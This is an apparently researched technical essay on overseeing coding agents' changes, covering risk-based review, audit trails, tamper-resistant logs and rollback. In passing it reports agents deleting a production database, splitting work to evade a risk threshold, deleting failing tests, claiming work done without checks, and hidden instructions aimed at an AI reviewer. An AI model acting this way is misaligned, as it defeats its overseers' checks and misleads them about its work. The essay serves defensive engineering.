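A 2019 survey by Google's DORA research programme found that software teams delivered more slowly when they needed sign-off from a change board or senior manager outside the team. It found no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. This is a correlation in survey answers from before coding agents existed, but it suggests that a company worried about agents' changes shouldn't expect much from sending them to a committee that doesn't know the code. The finding is not a reason to drop review by a colleague on the same team, which DORA recommends.

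### How many hours of review a company needs

Suppose each review takes 15 minutes and an engineer can spend two hours a day on reviews. For the last column, also suppose that 60% of changes need no reviewer, 35% need one and 5% need two.

| Changes a day | Hours, if every change has one reviewer | Engineers needed | Engineers needed after sorting by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 300 | 75 | 38 | 17 |
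| 3,000 | 750 | 375 | 169 |

At 30 changes a day, a team of ordinary size can review everything and has little reason to build a system for sorting out which changes need a reviewer. At 300, sorting frees about 20 engineers from two hours of daily reading. At 3,000, the company still needs 169 reviewers even if it sorts changes at these rates. If it has only the 38 who could cover 300 changes without sorting, they can review one change in ten as thoroughly or spend 90 seconds on every change. A company that keeps a universal review rule while its agents multiply will drift towards 90-second reviews without anyone deciding to.

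The real savings would be smaller, because the changes left for people are the harder ones. Agent-written code may also need more discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Zhong et al., 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The size of a change also matters. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests had a median of 495 changed lines and a median wait of 12.6 hours for a first human review, while other agents' much smaller pull requests waited one to four hours.

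Reviewers can become less careful at volumes well below 3,000 changes a day. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository at Vercel, a web hosting company, that receives over 400 pull requests a week. When every pull request needed human approval, the average wait for a merge was 29 hours. People approved more than half of the changes without a comment, and 18% of approvals were rubber stamps given in under five minutes. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but the company concluded that much of its mandatory review was done for show.

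### Sorting changes by risk

Vercel has a language model read each pull request's diff, title and description, and label it high-risk or low-risk. Changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure are high-risk and need human review. Styling, documentation, tests, refactoring and features that are still switched off are low-risk. Vercel's agent approves these, which satisfies branch protection. Regardless of the model's label, a pull request that touches 100 or more files is treated as high-risk, and any change to files with designated code owners needs human review.

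The model has to quote lines from the diff before it gives a label, so an engineer who doubts the label can see what it was based on. Each assessment costs about five cents.

As described, the model rates how much harm a change could do but doesn't look for bugs, so a buggy low-risk change will merge unless the tests catch the bug. That may be acceptable for a change to a colour or a help page, where a mistake does little harm.

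A company that also wants to require a second reviewer for some changes and block others needs more than two labels. The invoicing company from earlier examples could use the following scheme.

| Fact about the change | 0: merges automatically | 1: one reviewer | 2: two reviewers | 3: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files touched | Help pages, styling, new tests | Ordinary product code, existing tests | Login, payments, deployment settings | Scoring rules mixed with other changes |
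| Live data | Unaffected | Adds an optional column | Rewrites or deletes data that a tested backup covers | Deletes data with no tested backup |
| Permissions | Unchanged | Narrower | Wider for a person or service | Gives an agent access to production |
| Undoing it | Redeploy the previous version | Redeploy, plus a short written procedure | Restore from a backup | No known way |

The score is the highest number in any row, rather than the sum or average, so that several harmless facts can't outweigh a dangerous one. For example, a one-line change that makes every customer's invoices public touches one file, doesn't alter any data and takes a minute to reverse, although reversing it doesn't undo the disclosure. When several of a company's rules apply to a pull request, Claude Approvals likewise uses the strictest (Anthropic's documentation).

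Every change must pass the required checks before it merges, whatever its score. The scheme treats changes to existing tests more strictly than Vercel does, because an agent that deletes a failing test weakens the check that every later automatic merge relies on.

Suppose an agent changes the colour of the "overdue" label on the invoice list. It edits one styling file and touches no data or permissions, and the company can undo the change by redeploying the previous version. The change scores 0 on every row, so it merges as soon as the tests pass.

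The date fix from the first section looks just as small. It changed three lines, so a filter based on size would have let it through. But those lines are product code, so the fix scores 1, and a colleague who remembers the tax office's file can catch a mistake that the tests might not cover.

Next, an agent adds a role that lets a customer's outside accountant read that customer's invoices. This widens permissions, so the score is 2. It makes sense to choose one reviewer from the team that owns invoices and one from security. The invoice reviewer can tell whether accountants need this access, and the security reviewer can check that an accountant for one customer can't open another customer's invoices. Two reviewers from the same team would take as much time, and their checks would probably overlap more.

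Finally, an agent proposes deleting the old `notes` column because no code reads it any longer. That may be true, but customers typed those notes and nobody has tested restoring them. The score is 3, so the change can't merge no matter how many people approve it. The developer first has to reduce the risk, for example by restoring a recent backup to a test server and confirming that the notes are there. The score then falls to 2, and two people can decide whether to approve the change.

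A block like this is more useful than a third or fourth reviewer because it gets someone to do the missing work, whereas reviewers who see a tidy one-line deletion late in the day may well approve it.

### Why the agent must not set its own score

An agent that misjudges a change while writing it will probably misjudge it again when scoring its risk. The agent that emptied the Supabase site's database in July apparently mistook the command it ran for a comparison, so it would have had no reason to give that command a high risk score.

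The pipeline should therefore calculate the score under an identity that the coding agent can't use. It should read the rules from the shared branch, as Claude Approvals does. Ordinary code can establish most of the facts in the table, such as which files a diff changes, whether a command deletes a column, or whether a permissions file has a new entry. A language model is useful for the rest, such as working out whether a change to product code affects payments indirectly. It's safest to let the model raise the score set by the fixed rules, but never lower it. The author and the coding agent can have the same right, since a developer who is uneasy about a change should be able to ask for a reviewer.

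Vercel's classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes as high-risk. The rest get the low-risk label and can merge without human review unless a fixed rule catches them, which is why the fixed rules matter. Some of these changes may be harmless, and Vercel says it tuned the classifier to prefer false alarms. But it also says the label defaults to low when the model finds no evidence of risk in the code, so a dangerous change whose danger isn't visible in the diff would get the low label.

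Like other AI reviewers, the classifier is vulnerable to instructions hidden in the code. Vercel strips invisible characters from the input, tests the classifier against three kinds of hidden instruction on every deployment, and never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors. If the model fails or returns an invalid answer, a person reviews the change.

The company's claim that a successful attack would, at worst, get one low-risk pull request approved without review seems too optimistic. An attacker would try to get a high-risk change labelled as low-risk, and the main defence left would be the list of files with code owners. A company that copies this design should complete that list before turning on automatic approval.

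An agent can also get a lower score without any attack, by splitting its work. Two pull requests of 60 files each stay under a 100-file limit that a single pull request with all 120 files would exceed. When pull requests depend on one another, as in Bashi's stacked redesign, the pipeline should score the combined change and rescore it after every new commit.

Even a good scoring system will make mistakes that go unnoticed, because nobody reviews the changes it lets through. Vercel puts an "Incorrect?" link on every assessment and adds confirmed errors to its tests, but the link helps only if an engineer reads the assessment. Reviewing a random sample of these changes would give a better estimate of how often the scores are too low. If a company merges 180 of its 300 daily changes automatically and has someone read 5% of those 180 afterwards, that is nine changes a day, or a little over two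 hours of work. The reviews wouldn't delay any merge, and after a month the sample would include roughly 200 changes.

### What companies report about failures

Vercel reported that in its own trial it reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, so the two groups may have differed from the start, and the numbers are too small to show that either was safer. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%. Even that rate is low enough to support dropping the mandatory reviewer for styling, documentation and similar work. The results are much weaker evidence about ordinary product code, where the decisions are harder.

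The only rollback linked to an incident during the trial involved a change to how the site redirects visitors. The classifier had labelled the change high-risk, so a person reviewed it, but they missed the problem and approved it.

The trial may have improved the reviews that remained. Each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and the share of high-risk changes on which reviewers raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. But the share of high-risk changes that reviewers rubber-stamped barely changed, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

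In the post, Vercel doesn't say how many of the pull requests came from agents, or how long it watched each merged change before counting it as not reverted. It argues that compliance frameworks such as SOC 2 require a consistent, auditable process and don't specifically require manual peer review. Its head of governance helped design the system, and the company says it stayed compliant throughout, but it doesn't report an auditor's view.

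Intercom, which makes customer-service software, consulted its auditors before expanding automatic approval, according to Honeycomb. By April 2026 it was approving 19.2% of changes automatically. Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. Honeycomb warns that this comparison may favour AI, because if the easy changes go through automatically, people are left with the hard ones. The gap is tenfold, so the difference in tasks probably explains a good part of it.

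Honeycomb approves no changes automatically. The earlier figures, a rise from about 30 to about 70 pull requests a day, count only its busiest weekdays, and the average day is roughly half as busy. Incidents rose from about 18.5 a quarter in 2024 to 53 in the second quarter of 2026, a factor of 2.9, while pull requests rose by a factor of about 2.5 over roughly the same period. Even with human review of every change, incidents grew at least as fast as the volume of changes.

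These numbers don't show what would have happened without the reviewers. Honeycomb reports no catastrophic failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database, and credits a combination of defences, including review, narrow permissions and features it can switch off. But its post doesn't break down incidents by severity, which would be the natural evidence for its claim that failures have stayed small. Honeycomb also declines to say how many incidents AI caused, because it says AI is now too mixed into the work to isolate.

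Honeycomb has its own agent that writes changes without supervision once an engineer assigns it a task. It accounted for 3 merges in April and 70 in the four weeks of June, all still subject to human review. The company says that before it automates approval, it wants written rules that a reviewing agent can check, fast tests, monitoring that links a fault to the pull request that caused it, and a way to keep people informed about changes they didn't review. A weekly summary of automatic merges would be an easy way to keep them informed.

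Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* recommends layers of review by agents, with human review only for regulated and critical code. People can't review every change at Anthropic, which merged more than 30,000 on its busiest day in September. Claude writes about 80% of the merged code (Clinton, *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*).

*Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) describes how the Claude Code team reviews changes. The agent first runs the tests, and a separate agent reads the diff in a fresh session. Other agents then look for bugs and vote on one another's findings, and a security review blocks the merge while any of its findings remain open. After that, a classifier sets how many people must review the change, which can be none. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) also reports that human approval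 depends on risk.

From June to September, paddo reports, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the number of reverts may still have risen, and users are affected by the number of faults as well as the rate. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would have reverted 20% more changes than before.

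The post's main criticism is that every AI reviewer in this process is Claude, which matters most for changes that no person reads. In paddo's logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had already passed, though one developer's logs aren't enough to establish a general rate.

Automated checks have capacity limits too. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* says that the number of automated test and build jobs grew 25-fold in six months, and that the company patched its test-selection service three times before finding a lasting solution. For a company that merges changes without a reviewer, limited test capacity is a safety problem as well as a cost. If the tests fall behind, there will be pressure to run fewer of them, even though they are the main check on changes that nobody reads.

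Vercel's rollout of its system is worth copying even for a company that wants different rules. At first the classifier labelled every pull request without affecting any merge, and the company spent about three weeks correcting it. Engineers then saw the labels and could dispute them. After that stage, a low-risk label replaced a human approval. Before starting, Vercel had also put in writing that it would end the trial if reverts or rollbacks exceeded three times their usual rate, or if a team came to oppose it.

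## What must the audit trail record about an agent's change?

If a developer's change causes trouble months later, a colleague can ask the developer what they were trying to do, but nobody can ask an agent once its session ends. Kainan and Hershman (2026) argue in *Agentic process evidence* that companies built code review, approvals and audits around an author who stays available for questions. The audit trail for an agent's change therefore has to include facts that people used to remember, and no single system records all of them.

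### Eight questions about any change

Manji matched five questions an auditor might ask to the GitHub fields that contain the answers. The table extends that list with the request, the session and the deployment.

| Question | Source that can answer it | What that source can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for the change? | Ticket | Whether the agent kept to the request |
| Which session and model made it? | Agent transcript | Sessions that nobody captured |
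| What was the agent told? | Transcript, plus the instruction files in force that day | Which instructions affected the result |
| Who decided to accept it? | Approval from an account no agent can use | What that person read or understood |
| Which revision did they approve? | Repository's review record | Whether they looked at a stack's combined change as closely as at its parts |
| Which tests passed on it, and when? | Repository's check record | What the check contained at the time |
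| What reached production? | Deployment log for releases, cloud provider's log for direct commands | Who was using the credential, and why |
| Who altered a control meanwhile? | Hosting platform's audit log | Changes made before logging began or after old entries expired |

A required check can keep its name while its contents change. On 7 October, Bashi split its single test job into parallel jobs and gave the old name, `test`, to a final job that starts only after the others finish. A passing `test` check therefore means something different before and after that date, so a company needs a dated list of what each check contained.

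The approved commit and the deployed commit can also have different identifiers. Bashi squashed its pull requests, so GitHub combined the commits in each one into one new commit on main. The old commit's identifier appears in the approval and test records, while the new one's appears in the deployment log. The audit trail must include both, along with each commit's Git tree identifier, which depends only on the files. If the tree identifiers match, the merged files are identical to the ones the reviewer approved.

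The session that made a change is the hardest fact to recover afterwards. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) examined 45 agent sessions and found 24 pairs in which one session read files that another had written. The median gap between the write and the read was 8.8 days, and searching for sessions that started within ten minutes of another's end found only six of the pairs. Timing doesn't reliably show which sessions are linked, so the company should store the session's identifier when the agent makes the commit.

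Fee (2026), in *Can AI Agents Change Infrastructure and Stay Compliant?*, says the audit trail should also record changes to the agent's own configuration, because a new system prompt or tool can alter what the agent does in production. Fee works for Scalr, which sells a platform for managing infrastructure changes, but the advice also applies to teams that don't use the platform.

### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

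Many coding agents add a co-author line to their commit messages, but the line is ordinary text. Some sessions at Bashi left it out, and anyone who can write a commit can add it. One engineer there relied partly on a "(via Claude)" tag to tell who had prepared a change, and rated their own ability to tell at 2 out of 5.

A session identifier in a review comment has the same weakness if the agent types it in. It becomes useful when the comment comes from an account that only the agent uses, because the platform authenticates that account.

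An agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence too. Khan and Kumar K S collected every transcript of Copilot's agent mode on one author's workstation from April to October 2026. They divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893. They then used a set of rules to find any check after the last edit, such as running a test, a build or the changed script, or viewing the page in a browser.

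Under the rules, 224 episodes (25.1%) had no such check. To measure the rules' accuracy, the same author inspected 30 random episodes with each label. The label was correct for 25 of the unverified episodes and 29 of the verified ones. Corrected for these errors, the estimated share of code-editing episodes that ended unverified is 23.4% (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

The figure comes from one developer using one product, and the same developer judged the labels. It also depends on the rules, the first version of which missed many informal checks and gave 42.1%. As a measure of unchecked work, the figure is pushed up because the rules miss tests the developer ran outside the agent, and pushed down because they count a failed check as a check. The pipeline may also have tested the code later, so an unverified episode isn't necessarily an untested merge.

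Even so, about one in four is high enough that a company shouldn't accept "done" as proof of testing. The agent also marked 322 to-do items complete after editing files, and for 57.8% of them, no check came between the edit and the completion mark. Of the 3,548 requests to edit a file in the sessions, 40 never succeeded. A log that stores only requests would list those 40 edits as made, so the audit trail should record each result too.

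### Treating the agent's output as a request

Koch proposed in September 2026 that companies treat an agent's output as a set of claims, and decide separately whether the evidence for those claims is enough to authorise a merge or a deployment.

Each source of evidence may establish only certain facts. A test run can show that the tests passed, but not that a person authorised the change. A second AI reviewer can reassess the change, but can't count as organisationally independent. If two results about the same claim conflict, the passing result doesn't override the failing one.

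The system records each decision in a "gate receipt", which names the exact revision, the policy version, the evidence accepted and rejected, and any exceptions. A change that goes ahead under an exception is marked "waived", not "pass". That distinction would have helped at Bashi, where the log listed merges with failed tests as green. Koch also separates permission to deploy from the deployment and its outcome, since the outcome may be unknown if a deployment times out.

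Koch has tested the rules only on encoded scenarios. But a company could adopt the receipt on its own, because most of the receipt's fields already exist somewhere.

### Making records hard to alter or forge

An agent that runs under a developer's login can usually edit that developer's files, including the saved transcripts. The simplest protection is to send each log entry immediately to storage that allows new entries but not edits or deletions. The agent's credentials for that storage should only let it add entries. Kainan and Hershman would also keep the signing key outside the agent's reach.

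A hash chain makes tampering detectable. Each entry includes a short fingerprint, called a hash, of the previous entry, so altering one entry breaks every later link. Khan and Kumar K S changed one entry in the middle of a chain of 42,398, and the check detected it. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute every hash, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere.

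Stamping audit records with a key stored on the agent's machine gives little protection against tampering by the agent. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a tool that works this way. According to the paper, the stamp catches accidental damage but not tampering by a hostile process running as the same user, which could read the key and forge a valid stamp.

Signed commits can also attribute an agent's work to a developer. Git accepts any author name, while a signature ties the commit to a key. If an agent works on a developer's laptop where Git signs automatically, its commits carry the developer's signature, which makes the wrong attribution look more reliable, so the agent needs its own key. Squashing a pull request also replaces its signed commits with a new one on main, so the original signatures survive only in the pull request's history.

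### Signed statements about each step

in-toto is an open framework in which whoever performs a step, such as building the software, signs a statement about it. The statement identifies the commit or file by its hash and lists claims about it. A verifier can then check that the expected parties performed the expected steps. According to *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026), in-toto and related tools establish who performed which build or release step, but don't capture the detailed course of AI-assisted development.

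Kainan and Hershman propose an in-toto statement for each commit an agent helped to make. It would record the model requested, the model that responded, the tools, the guidelines the agent received, the accountable owner and any reviewers. It would also cite every session log by its hash. A deployment gate could then reject any commit without a statement.

A signature shows that a known signer produced the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but, as the paper acknowledges, not that the statement is complete or true. In the paper's sample record, the hash given for a newly written source file is the hash of an empty file, and the record could still have been validly signed with that error in it. The sample also lists the same developer as owner and reviewer, so a filled-in reviewer field doesn't establish that a second person reviewed the change. The paper reports no deployment,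 and both authors work for JFrog, which sells the kind of registry the design needs.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification that sets requirements for such evidence. Its rules for source code have been part of the released specification since version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced that November, although Manji cites them as a working draft. SLSA's site still listed version 1.2 as current in June 2026.

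SLSA's *Source* defines four levels. The first requires version control. The second requires the hosting platform to preserve the history and issue, for each new revision, a tamper-resistant statement of who made the change, when, and which controls applied. The third requires the organisation to enforce its own controls continuously. The fourth requires two trusted persons to agree to the final revision of every change to a protected branch.

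The specification defines a trusted person as a human. A change that an agent submits under its own identity therefore needs two human reviewers to reach level four, whereas a change that a person submits needs only one other reviewer. The specification makes an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a dependency updater, if no single party can influence its identity or code. A coding agent that follows one developer's prompts would probably not qualify.

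Under SLSA, if a revision enters a branch while a control is off, the organisation can claim continuous enforcement only from a later revision. Bashi's ten-second suspension would have restarted the period of continuous enforcement. SLSA lets each platform choose the format of its detailed statements, so a company that moves between platforms can't expect its records to match.

### A complete record for one change

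The invoicing company's new purchase-order column could have the following record. The names, times and identifiers are invented.

| Field | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Ticket 212 from Ruth in support, 09:10: customers need purchase-order numbers on invoices | Ticketing system |
| Session | Session 7f3a, started by Ines, a developer, at 09:42 | Agent host's log |
| Agent and model | The agent's account, program version, model requested and model that answered | Session log |
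| Instructions | Ines's prompt, the instruction file at commit 81d0 and the list of permitted tools | Redacted transcript, cited by hash |
| Proposed revision | Commit 4c1e, tree a77b | Repository |
| Tests | `test` ran on 4c1e from 10:31 to 10:36 and passed; it covered the migration and the application | Check record and dated job list |
| Decision to accept | Marek, a colleague, approved 4c1e at 10:52, noting "column is optional, old invoices still print" | Repository |
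| Merge | Marek merged at 10:53, which created commit 9b07, tree a77b | Repository |
| Decision to release | Ines approved the deployment at 11:05 | Deployment log |
| Deployment | Job released 9b07 at 11:06 and altered the `invoices` table once | Deployment log and database log |
| Control changes | None from 09:42 to 11:07 | Platform's audit log |
| Exceptions | None | Emergency-change register |

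The matching trees show that Marek's merge added nothing to the files he had approved. The audit trail includes the database log because the deployment log might show only that the job succeeded. If the migration had also dropped a column, which the job's credential would have allowed, the database log would show it.

"None" in the row for control changes is meaningful only if someone searched a log that would have contained them. A company without that log should enter "unknown". The record can't show how carefully Marek read the migration, though his note gives a later reader something to check.

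Assembling this record by hand would take longer than adding the column, so the pipeline should assemble and sign it under an identity the coding agent can't use.

### Keeping transcripts without spreading secrets

Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, according to Manji. By the time of the Bashi study, no transcripts survived from the first eight weeks of the repository it examined. A type 2 audit covers a period of months, and the auditor may ask in July about a change from January. By then the company's repository would still show the approval, but nobody could recover what the agent was told. Companies should copy each transcript to protected storage when the session ends and keep it at least until the audit covering it is complete. Transcripts need little space, since the 45 sessions that Khan and Kumar K S studied took up 76 megabytes.

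The transcripts' contents are a bigger problem because they can include credentials and customer data. In 16 of those sessions, 1,326 records contained strings that looked like credentials. Only 44 were in the human's prompts, while 654 were in the agent's messages and 628 were in the commands and other inputs it passed to tools. Telling staff not to paste passwords would therefore have prevented few of them directly. An agent that queries a live table can also copy customers' data into its transcript.

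Khan and Kumar K S filter records before storing them. They keep only permitted fields, leave out messages, commands and tool output by default, and replace anything that resembles a credential with a label. The resulting log was a fifth of the original size and contained no credential matches, but it doesn't show what the agent was told.

Keeping two stores would resolve this. The company can keep the small log for years and let reviewers and auditors read it freely. It can keep redacted transcripts for a shorter time, limit access to security staff and people investigating a particular change, and log each time someone opens a transcript. Developers shouldn't be able to delete transcripts of their own sessions, and agents shouldn't be able to read any transcripts.

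The company should redact the transcript before computing its hash, because any later edit would make the file fail verification. Pattern matching will miss a customer's name or an unusual password, so the company still needs to restrict access to the transcript. It also has to revoke any live credential it finds, since redacting one copy leaves the credential in the others.

Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests*, argue against giving reviewers raw transcripts, which are long and may contain secrets and outdated conclusions. They propose that an agent summarize each transcript, with links from its claims to the underlying material, and that a person confirm the summary. They designed this for code from outside contributors, but an auditor could use such a summary to find the relevant part of a long session. The summary shouldn't replace the transcript, because it is again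 an agent's account of an agent's work.

The company will sometimes have to remove a customer's data from a stored transcript. SLSA allows deletions from a repository's history only for legal or privacy reasons, under a documented process, and recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person authorise each one. The same rule would suit transcripts, with a log of who removed what and why.

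## How can an agent's change be undone?

An audit trail can identify the change that caused the damage. Developers often start the repair with `git revert`, which adds a commit that reverses the edits of an earlier one. This restores the code in the repository, but production keeps running the faulty version until someone deploys the reverted code. Deploying it doesn't undo changes the faulty version made to the database or servers, or recall any emails it sent.

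### Six kinds of change

The examples use the same invoicing company as before.

| What changed | Example | How to undo it | What may stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | New date format | Redeploy the previous build | Invoices already sent with the wrong date |
| Configuration | Shorter time limit for card payments | Set the old value again, if someone recorded it | Payments that failed in the meantime |
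| Database structure | Dropped `notes` column | Add the column and refill it from a backup | Notes newer than the backup |
| Stored data | Script that rounds every total | Restore the old totals from a backup | Figures that customers have exported |
| Infrastructure | Deleted storage volume | Rebuild it and restore its contents | Contents newer than the backup |
| Outside effects | 4,000 mistaken payment reminders | Send a correction | Customers have read them |

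Reverting a commit can also help undo a configuration change, but only if the company keeps its settings in the repository. AWS's *OPS06-BP01 Plan for unsuccessful changes* warns that a company can't effectively track or revert changes staff make to infrastructure by hand.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. Someone must have saved the earlier state in full, whoever undoes the change must already have the right to write that state back, and nobody outside can have seen the changed state or acted on it. The date fix meets the first two conditions but fails the third as soon as a customer receives an invoice.

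People can disagree about whether a change is reversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools that agents can call, on a scale from "no effect" to "irreversible". Sufi then rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help. The ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 tools, and Sufi rated 67 of the other 73 as harder to reverse than the draft had. Part of the difference came from assumptions about whether outsiders had seen the result. A company that classifies its own changes by reversibility should write those assumptions down.

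### Redeploying the previous build

A build is the finished package that a pipeline makes from one commit. The company should keep the old build, because rebuilding the same code can pull in a different dependency (Caimito Agile Life, *Your Coding Agent Is Not a Deployment Pipeline*, 2026).

1. The deployment service finds the last build that worked and confirms that it can still read the current data.
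2. It starts that build and sends customers' requests to it.
3. Someone, or an automated test, creates a real invoice, since a home page can load while the rest of the program is broken.
4. A developer reverts the faulty commit in the repository. Otherwise the next deployment brings the fault back.

Step 2 is fastest if the old build is still running. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes running the old and new versions side by side for a set time after the switch, so that one action can send traffic back to the old version. The company pays for two sets of servers during that time.

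Redeploying an earlier build is less precise when agents are making changes. If a company merges 300 changes in an eight-hour day and notices a fault after two hours, redeploying the build from before the fault also removes about 75 later changes, some of which may be security fixes. Reverting only the faulty commit and rebuilding keeps those changes, but it takes longer and produces a combination of changes that nobody has run before.

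### Switching a feature off

A feature flag is a setting that turns part of a program on or off while it runs. The company deploys the new code with the flag off, turns it on later, and can turn it off again without deploying anything.

A feature flag can undo a change only if a developer built it in beforehand. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) notes that adding one during an outage requires the deployment the company wants to avoid. A flag also can't help if the old code it switches back to needs a database column that the change removed.

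Turning on a feature flag changes production, so Vercel's practice of merging switched-off features without a human reviewer is sensible only if someone reviews each feature before it goes live. According to Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, Amazon sends flag and configuration changes, like code, through pipelines that can detect and reverse a bad change.

Changes to settings can do as much harm as changes to code. One example, recounted by paddo, is Cloudflare's outage in November 2025, which lasted nearly six hours. A change to database permissions, made outside the code pipeline, produced an oversized file. The file triggered an existing defect in the company's proxy software and crashed it.

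### Releasing to a small share of traffic

In a canary release, the new version first receives a small share of requests. The deployment service compares the new version's errors with those of the old version and either continues or reverses the release. *Canary Analysis* (2018) describes Google's system, which tests whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. If a card processor fails, for example, both versions produce errors, so the system doesn't attribute the problem to the new version.

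**Illustrative calculation: how long does a 1% release take to reveal a fault?** Suppose the invoicing service handles 100 requests a second and one request in 1,000 normally fails. A 1% release then receives 3,600 requests an hour, of which 3.6 fail if nothing is wrong. The company wants to reverse no more than 1% of healthy releases and to catch 90% of faulty ones. If errors occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these waiting times:

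| True error rate | Errors expected from a healthy release | Reverse at | Wait at 1% | Wait at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal | 2.1 | 7 errors | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| 2 times normal | 18.6 | 30 errors | 5.2 hours | 31 minutes |
| 1.2 times normal | 354 | 399 errors | 4.1 days | 9.8 hours |

The wait is the expected number of errors divided by 3.6 errors an hour, or by 36 an hour for a 10% release. The table is based on a single check at the end of the wait. A service that checks every minute needs a higher threshold, or it will reverse more healthy releases.

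These figures fit Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, which says that a 1% release usually lasts from a few hours to a day and can show a fivefold rise in crashes but not subtle changes. At a small company that gets one request a second, a 1% release would need about three weeks to reveal a doubling of errors, so the company has to start with more than 1% or rely more on tests.

Long waits also conflict with the pace of agents. The company with 300 merges a day would accumulate nearly 190 during a five-hour wait in working hours. It would then have to release them in batches, and a fault in one change would force it to roll back the whole batch.

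Reversals can be common even at a careful company. paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payment services 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments. Stripe didn't say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms, so the total doesn't show how well its checks work. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends measuring the share of faulty releases that a system reverses and the share of healthy releases that it reverses by mistake. In the paper's invented example, a system reverses 18 of 20 faulty releases and 2 of 20 healthy ones, so it catches 90% of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 10%.

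A canary release doesn't protect data that both versions share. If the new version writes wrong totals into the database, the old version will read them.

### Changing a database in stages

The most common reason Amazon's engineers can't roll back a release is a change in how programs store or exchange information, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. Once the new version has written data in a new format, the old version can't read it. The change can look trivial to a reviewer, who may see only one changed number. In one example, two servers exchange a signal every five seconds to show that they are running, and a developer changes the interval to ten. During the deployment, servers running the old code treat the updated ones as failed and drop the connection.

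AWS splits a change to a data format into two deployments. The first, "Prepare", updates every server to read both formats while still writing the old one. The second, "Activate", starts writing the new format. AWS can reverse either deployment, but not both together once servers have written data in the new format. It therefore usually confirms that every server has received the first deployment, then waits a few days before starting the second.

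Suppose the invoicing company stores due dates as text in a column called `due` and wants a proper date column, `due_date`.

1. Add `due_date` as an optional column. The old code ignores it.
2. Deploy code that writes both columns and reads `due`.
3. Fill in `due_date` for old invoices and compare the two columns.
4. Deploy code that reads `due_date` but still writes both. If it fails, the previous build still finds correct dates in `due`.
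5. After several days, deploy code that no longer uses `due`.
6. After another wait and a tested backup, drop `due`.

An agent asked to "replace the text column with a date column" may well put all six steps into one pull request, because the result passes the tests. A required check can reject any pull request that drops a column that the version in production still uses.

AWS also tests rollbacks by deploying the new version to half of a test fleet, then to all of it, and then rolling back, with simulated traffic running throughout. This is worth automating for agents' changes, since a test suite that runs only the new version can't detect that the old one has become unusable.

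### Recovering stored data

Most production databases write each change to a log before applying it. For point-in-time recovery, the company keeps a periodic full copy and all the log entries since. To undo a deletion at 14:07, it loads the last full copy into a separate database and replays the log up to 14:06.

Copying the damaged rows back from the 14:06 copy is usually better than replacing the live database with it, which would lose everything customers had done since then. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem with files. In eight of their tests, someone else edited a file after the agent did, and restoring the saved file erased the later edit every time. A merge kept the later edit in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

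**How much data can be lost between backups?** Suppose customers create 50 invoices an hour around the clock, and an agent deletes the database at a random moment. On average, the deletion comes halfway between two backups.

| Backup interval | Average loss | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 600 invoices | 1,200 invoices |
| 1 hour | 25 invoices | 50 invoices |
| 5 minutes (copied log) | About 2 invoices | About 4 invoices |

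If the newest daily backup is unusable, the greatest possible loss doubles to 2,400, which is a good reason to test restores. Frequent backups also help less when nobody notices the damage. If a script corrupts totals for ten days and the company keeps backups for seven, every remaining backup contains wrong totals.

Backups also need protection from the agent. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume that the agent deleted. A company can copy its backups to a second account with different administrators. If the production account can add copies there but can't delete or overwrite them, even a token with full access to production can't destroy those copies.

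Delayed deletion protects data written since the last backup. The service hides a deleted volume immediately but erases it only after a set time, which is now 48 hours at Railway. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday at 18:00, a 48-hour delay ends on Sunday at 18:00, before anyone returns to work, so the service should alert someone at once. The agent also mustn't have permission to shorten the delay. Companies can build a similar safeguard into the agent's tools. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental system for repairing cloud services that can replace a file deletion with a move to a backup volume and refuses actions that can't be undone.

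### Payments and emails

Restoring a backup can't recall a sent email or reverse a mistaken charge. The company can only compensate, for example with a correction or a refund. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) notes that compensation is a separate operation that needs its own permissions and can fail. Even a successful refund doesn't cover an overdraft fee that the charge caused.

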